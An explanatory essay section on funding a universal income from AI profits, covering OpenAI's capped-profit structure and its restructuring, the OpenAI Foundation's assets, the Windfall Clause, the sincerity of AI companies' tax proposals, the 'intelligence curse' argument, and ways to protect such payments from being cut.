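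But a cap can put investors off even if they will probably never reach it. An investment with a 90% chance of returning five times the money and a 10% chance of returning 200 times returns 24.5 times on average. With a cap of 20 times, the average drops to 6.5, so a limit that applies in one case out of ten removes nearly three-quarters of the expected return. An investor who could buy uncapped shares in a similar company would want a large discount on the capped ones. Lovely reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part because of its nonprofit governance. OpenAI was seeking permission to change when it said this, but one would expect investors to be reluctant when a company limits their returns and its rivals don't.

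### What replaced the cap

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every owner holds ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of them, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year.

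Whether the nonprofit lost by this exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually makes. OpenAI negotiated the caps privately with each investor, so the next table uses invented terms. In it, investors put in $50 billion with an average cap of ten times their investment, which entitles them to the first $500 billion the company pays its owners. The last column leaves out the warrant, which would add to the amounts in its bottom rows.

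| Total paid to owners over the company's life | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $680 billion | $180 billion | $177 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.4 trillion | $8 trillion |

The Foundation is better off with shares if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and it can raise money from them now. It is far worse off if OpenAI becomes the most valuable company in history, which is also when people are most likely to need a universal income. Lovely got the $30.9 trillion figure by applying the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's potential value to the share OpenAI might capture. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up most of the profit rights in a company worth well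 over $500 billion. He is right that the public's stake in the largest outcomes shrank, though "theft" is a strong word for a deal that two attorneys general allowed.

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) identifies three features that set the old OpenAI apart: a nonprofit in control, caps on returns, and a duty to put safety before profit. The caps are gone. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, keeps formal control because it appoints and can replace every director of the company. At the time of the change, though, the same people sat on both boards, except for Zico Kolter, who leads the safety committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions, including 21 days' notice before anyone restricts the nonprofit's governing rights. The directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' money, when they decide about safety, but no such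 rule covers how much the Foundation gives away.

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls the restructured OpenAI "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". Musk, an early donor, argued in court that OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. In May 2026 a jury rejected the case because he had sued too late, without deciding whether he was right (Sharon Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Enforcement now depends mainly on the two attorneys general, who are elected. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, has published five indicators for judging whether OpenAI takes its charitable mission seriously.

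The Foundation's stake and its right to more shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, a tiny fraction of its assets, but it had started the year with only $14 million. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

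The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion in all. Fortune reported in March 2026 that the first $1 billion, about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets, would go to health research and to reducing AI's harm to jobs, the economy and mental health. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, but 5% of its assets would be about $8 billion. If it sold everything and divided the money among American adults, each would get about $620 once, or 19 days of a universal income of $1,000 a month.

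### A promise about extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies voluntarily sign binding contracts to give away part of their profits once those profits pass a level no company has reached, such as 1% of the world's output. That is roughly $1.2 trillion a year, about 11 times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that promised half of its profits above that level and then made $2 trillion in profit in a year would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for each person on Earth.

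The main attraction of a windfall clause is that signing costs almost nothing while such profits look remote. OpenAI's cap was attractive in 2019 for the same reason, and investors pushed against it when large profits began to look possible. Investors would probably press a company to escape a windfall clause at the same point. The clause has some protection that the cap lacked, because the other party to the contract could sue. It would also leave shareholders half of each extra dollar, while the cap left them nothing. If all the leading developers signed before anyone knew which of them would win, none would be at a disadvantage with investors. A company that is already far ahead has less reason to sign.

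### Public relations or policy

AI companies have mostly offered support for laws that don't exist yet. In the policy paper that proposed a public wealth fund, OpenAI also called for higher capital gains taxes on the richest, corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes related to automated labour, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. These proposals fit a company's incentive to support taxes that others would also pay. Shareholders of every company pay capital gains tax, and the firms that replace workers might pay much of a tax on automated labour. A tax on sustained returns would collect nothing from OpenAI while it is losing money. OpenAI named no rates, but it admitted that the gains could end up concentrated in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

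Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, reads OpenAI's paper as marketing in the form of policy proposals. He compares it with OpenAI's response to an actual bill, California's SB 1047. The bill would have required outside audits of the most powerful AI models, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and it would have set up public computing power for researchers. OpenAI opposed it and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI proposed audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected to the bill's details, or to a single state writing the rules.

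SB 1047 was a safety bill, so it is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI would do about a tax, but it shows that a company won't necessarily support a rule just because it applies to all large developers. Lovely gives an example closer to the problem of collecting taxes. OpenAI executives told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it couldn't restructure, although Altman later said he had told the attorney general that it would not threaten to leave if sued. A state that wants to tax a company has to take such threats seriously, even if they are bluffs.

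Still, there is a good case that the proposals are sincere. A leader who wants to be taxed has good reason to ask for a tax that rivals pay too, so refusing to pay alone isn't evidence of bad faith. OpenAI also paid for much of the Texas and Illinois cash trial, whose results disappointed many supporters of a universal income, and Anthropic has moved 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit. The AI Pledge for Humanity has more than 1,000 signatures, including that of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Signers promise to put money from their AI earnings into such programmes, but the pledge doesn't set a percentage.

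The proposals can be useful even if they are public relations. A legislator who writes a tax on AI returns can quote OpenAI's support for one, and the company would find it awkward to oppose its own idea. Bernie Sanders's bill to create a fund is a poor test of sincerity, because a company can have good reasons to resist giving up half its shares. A modest tax on all AI sales, with a set rate and starting date, would be a fairer test.

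### Why a government might stop paying

A government can force companies to pay, so a universal income need not depend on their goodwill. But it would still depend on the government's willingness to make them pay. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago builds on an essay by Rudolf Laine to argue that AI could weaken states' reasons for looking after their people. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have bad governments. A ruler who lives on oil revenue doesn't need a healthy, educated population to pay taxes. Drago expects states and companies that live on income from AI to be in the same position.

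Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a training course that raises someone's pay by $5,000 a year. American federal taxes take roughly a quarter of a $60,000 salary, counting the employer's payroll tax, so the government gets back about $1,200 a year and recovers its money in a little over eight years. If employers have no use for the person at any level of skill, the government never recovers the money, and it will pay for the course only because it wants to or voters insist.

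In Alexander's summary of Laine's essay, the need for workers is part of how rich countries became democracies. Industrial economies needed educated people who could move and work freely. Once those people had some power, they demanded the vote, and then a share of the income. An online essay, *The benevolence of the butcher*, compares Altman's 2021 plan to relying on the butcher's kindness for dinner, since strikes are pointless when nobody wants the labour. Rulers have also needed soldiers and police officers, some of whom have refused to fire on crowds, but machines doing those jobs might not refuse.

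People could also receive an income without having much political power. Some Gulf monarchies use oil money to give their citizens secure jobs and free services without giving them much say in government. This suggests that a state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still pay them generously. But the payments depend on the ruler's judgement, and the foreign workers who do much of the labour have little claim to them.

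### Why it might carry on

However, Trammell and Ho point to the pensions and disability benefits that rich countries already pay. They explain how such payments can last without anyone being especially kind. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others in effect act against the cheat, because their own taxes pay for the courts and inspectors. Each keeps paying to avoid the same treatment. This arrangement can last a long time, although a shock could upset it. Trammell and Ho have less confidence in pure philanthropy, which would last only as long as the owners of the robots kept expecting donations from each other.

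Pensioners are an encouraging comparison but not a close one. Workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old, and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. The owners of AI companies have no similar reason to expect to live on a universal income. But the recipients, unlike pensioners, could be a majority of voters. Alexander thinks voters who now put up with great fortunes because capitalism brings growth would be less patient with rich people who were no longer needed for it, and he finds it fairly likely that governments would step in with taxes.

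The butcher comparison also misdescribes a tax. The state can make the butcher pay, so people who eat because of a tax don't depend on his kindness. They depend on elections still deciding who runs the state, and on the state being strong enough to collect. Alexander considers the second condition too. A government is safer if several AI companies are strong enough to check each other, or if it controls powerful AI itself. He also wonders whether AI systems will be instructed to obey their maker or the government when the two conflict.

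Voting gives people influence only over their own government. A displaced clerk in Portugal can vote for a Portuguese tax, but not for an American tax on the company that supplied the AI. In a country that has no AI industry and little left to tax, people would depend on foreign voters, who have far less reason to keep paying.

### Making payments hard to cancel

Alaska's dividend shows how a popular payment can shrink. The state constitution protects the principal of the oil fund, but the dividend comes out of the fund's earnings. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen and left a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident got $1,022. The next year Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature had to approve the dividend like other spending, even though a formula for it was already in law. Mike Dunleavy won the following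 election for governor after promising to restore the full amount, but the state has kept paying less than the formula would give.

A government that wanted to protect a universal income more firmly would have several ways to do it, shown here for the United States.

| Form of payment | What it takes to stop it | How it can shrink anyway |
|---|---|---|
| An item in the yearly budget | An ordinary majority, or simply no agreement on a budget | Inflation |
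| A right in the constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states | Inflation, if the sum is fixed |
| A public fund that pays dividends | An ordinary majority, unless the constitution protects the payments as well as the assets | Falling share prices, or spending on something else |
| Shares that each person owns | A law taking the shares, with compensation, or a heavy tax on them | Falling share prices, or owners who sell |

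Inflation is the easiest way to cut a payment because nobody has to vote for it. At 3% inflation, a fixed $1,000 payment will buy in ten years what $744 buys now. A constitutional right would therefore need to set the payment by a rule, such as a share of national income, instead of fixing a dollar amount. A badly written rule is hard to correct, and 13 states can block an amendment that adds a right as easily as one that removes it.

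Courts already protect personal shares as property, and a government that wanted to seize them would face millions of owners. But a family that sells its shares to pay the rent loses that protection even if no one breaks a promise. A government could prevent this by forbidding sales and letting people spend only the dividends, but the family would still be short of rent money now.

People will find it easier to get whichever form they prefer while employers and governments still need their work. If Drago is right, workers who could strike for a constitutional right today might later have only their votes to press for it. If Trammell and Ho are right, workers would still lose little by securing it early, though the rule may not suit a future economy.
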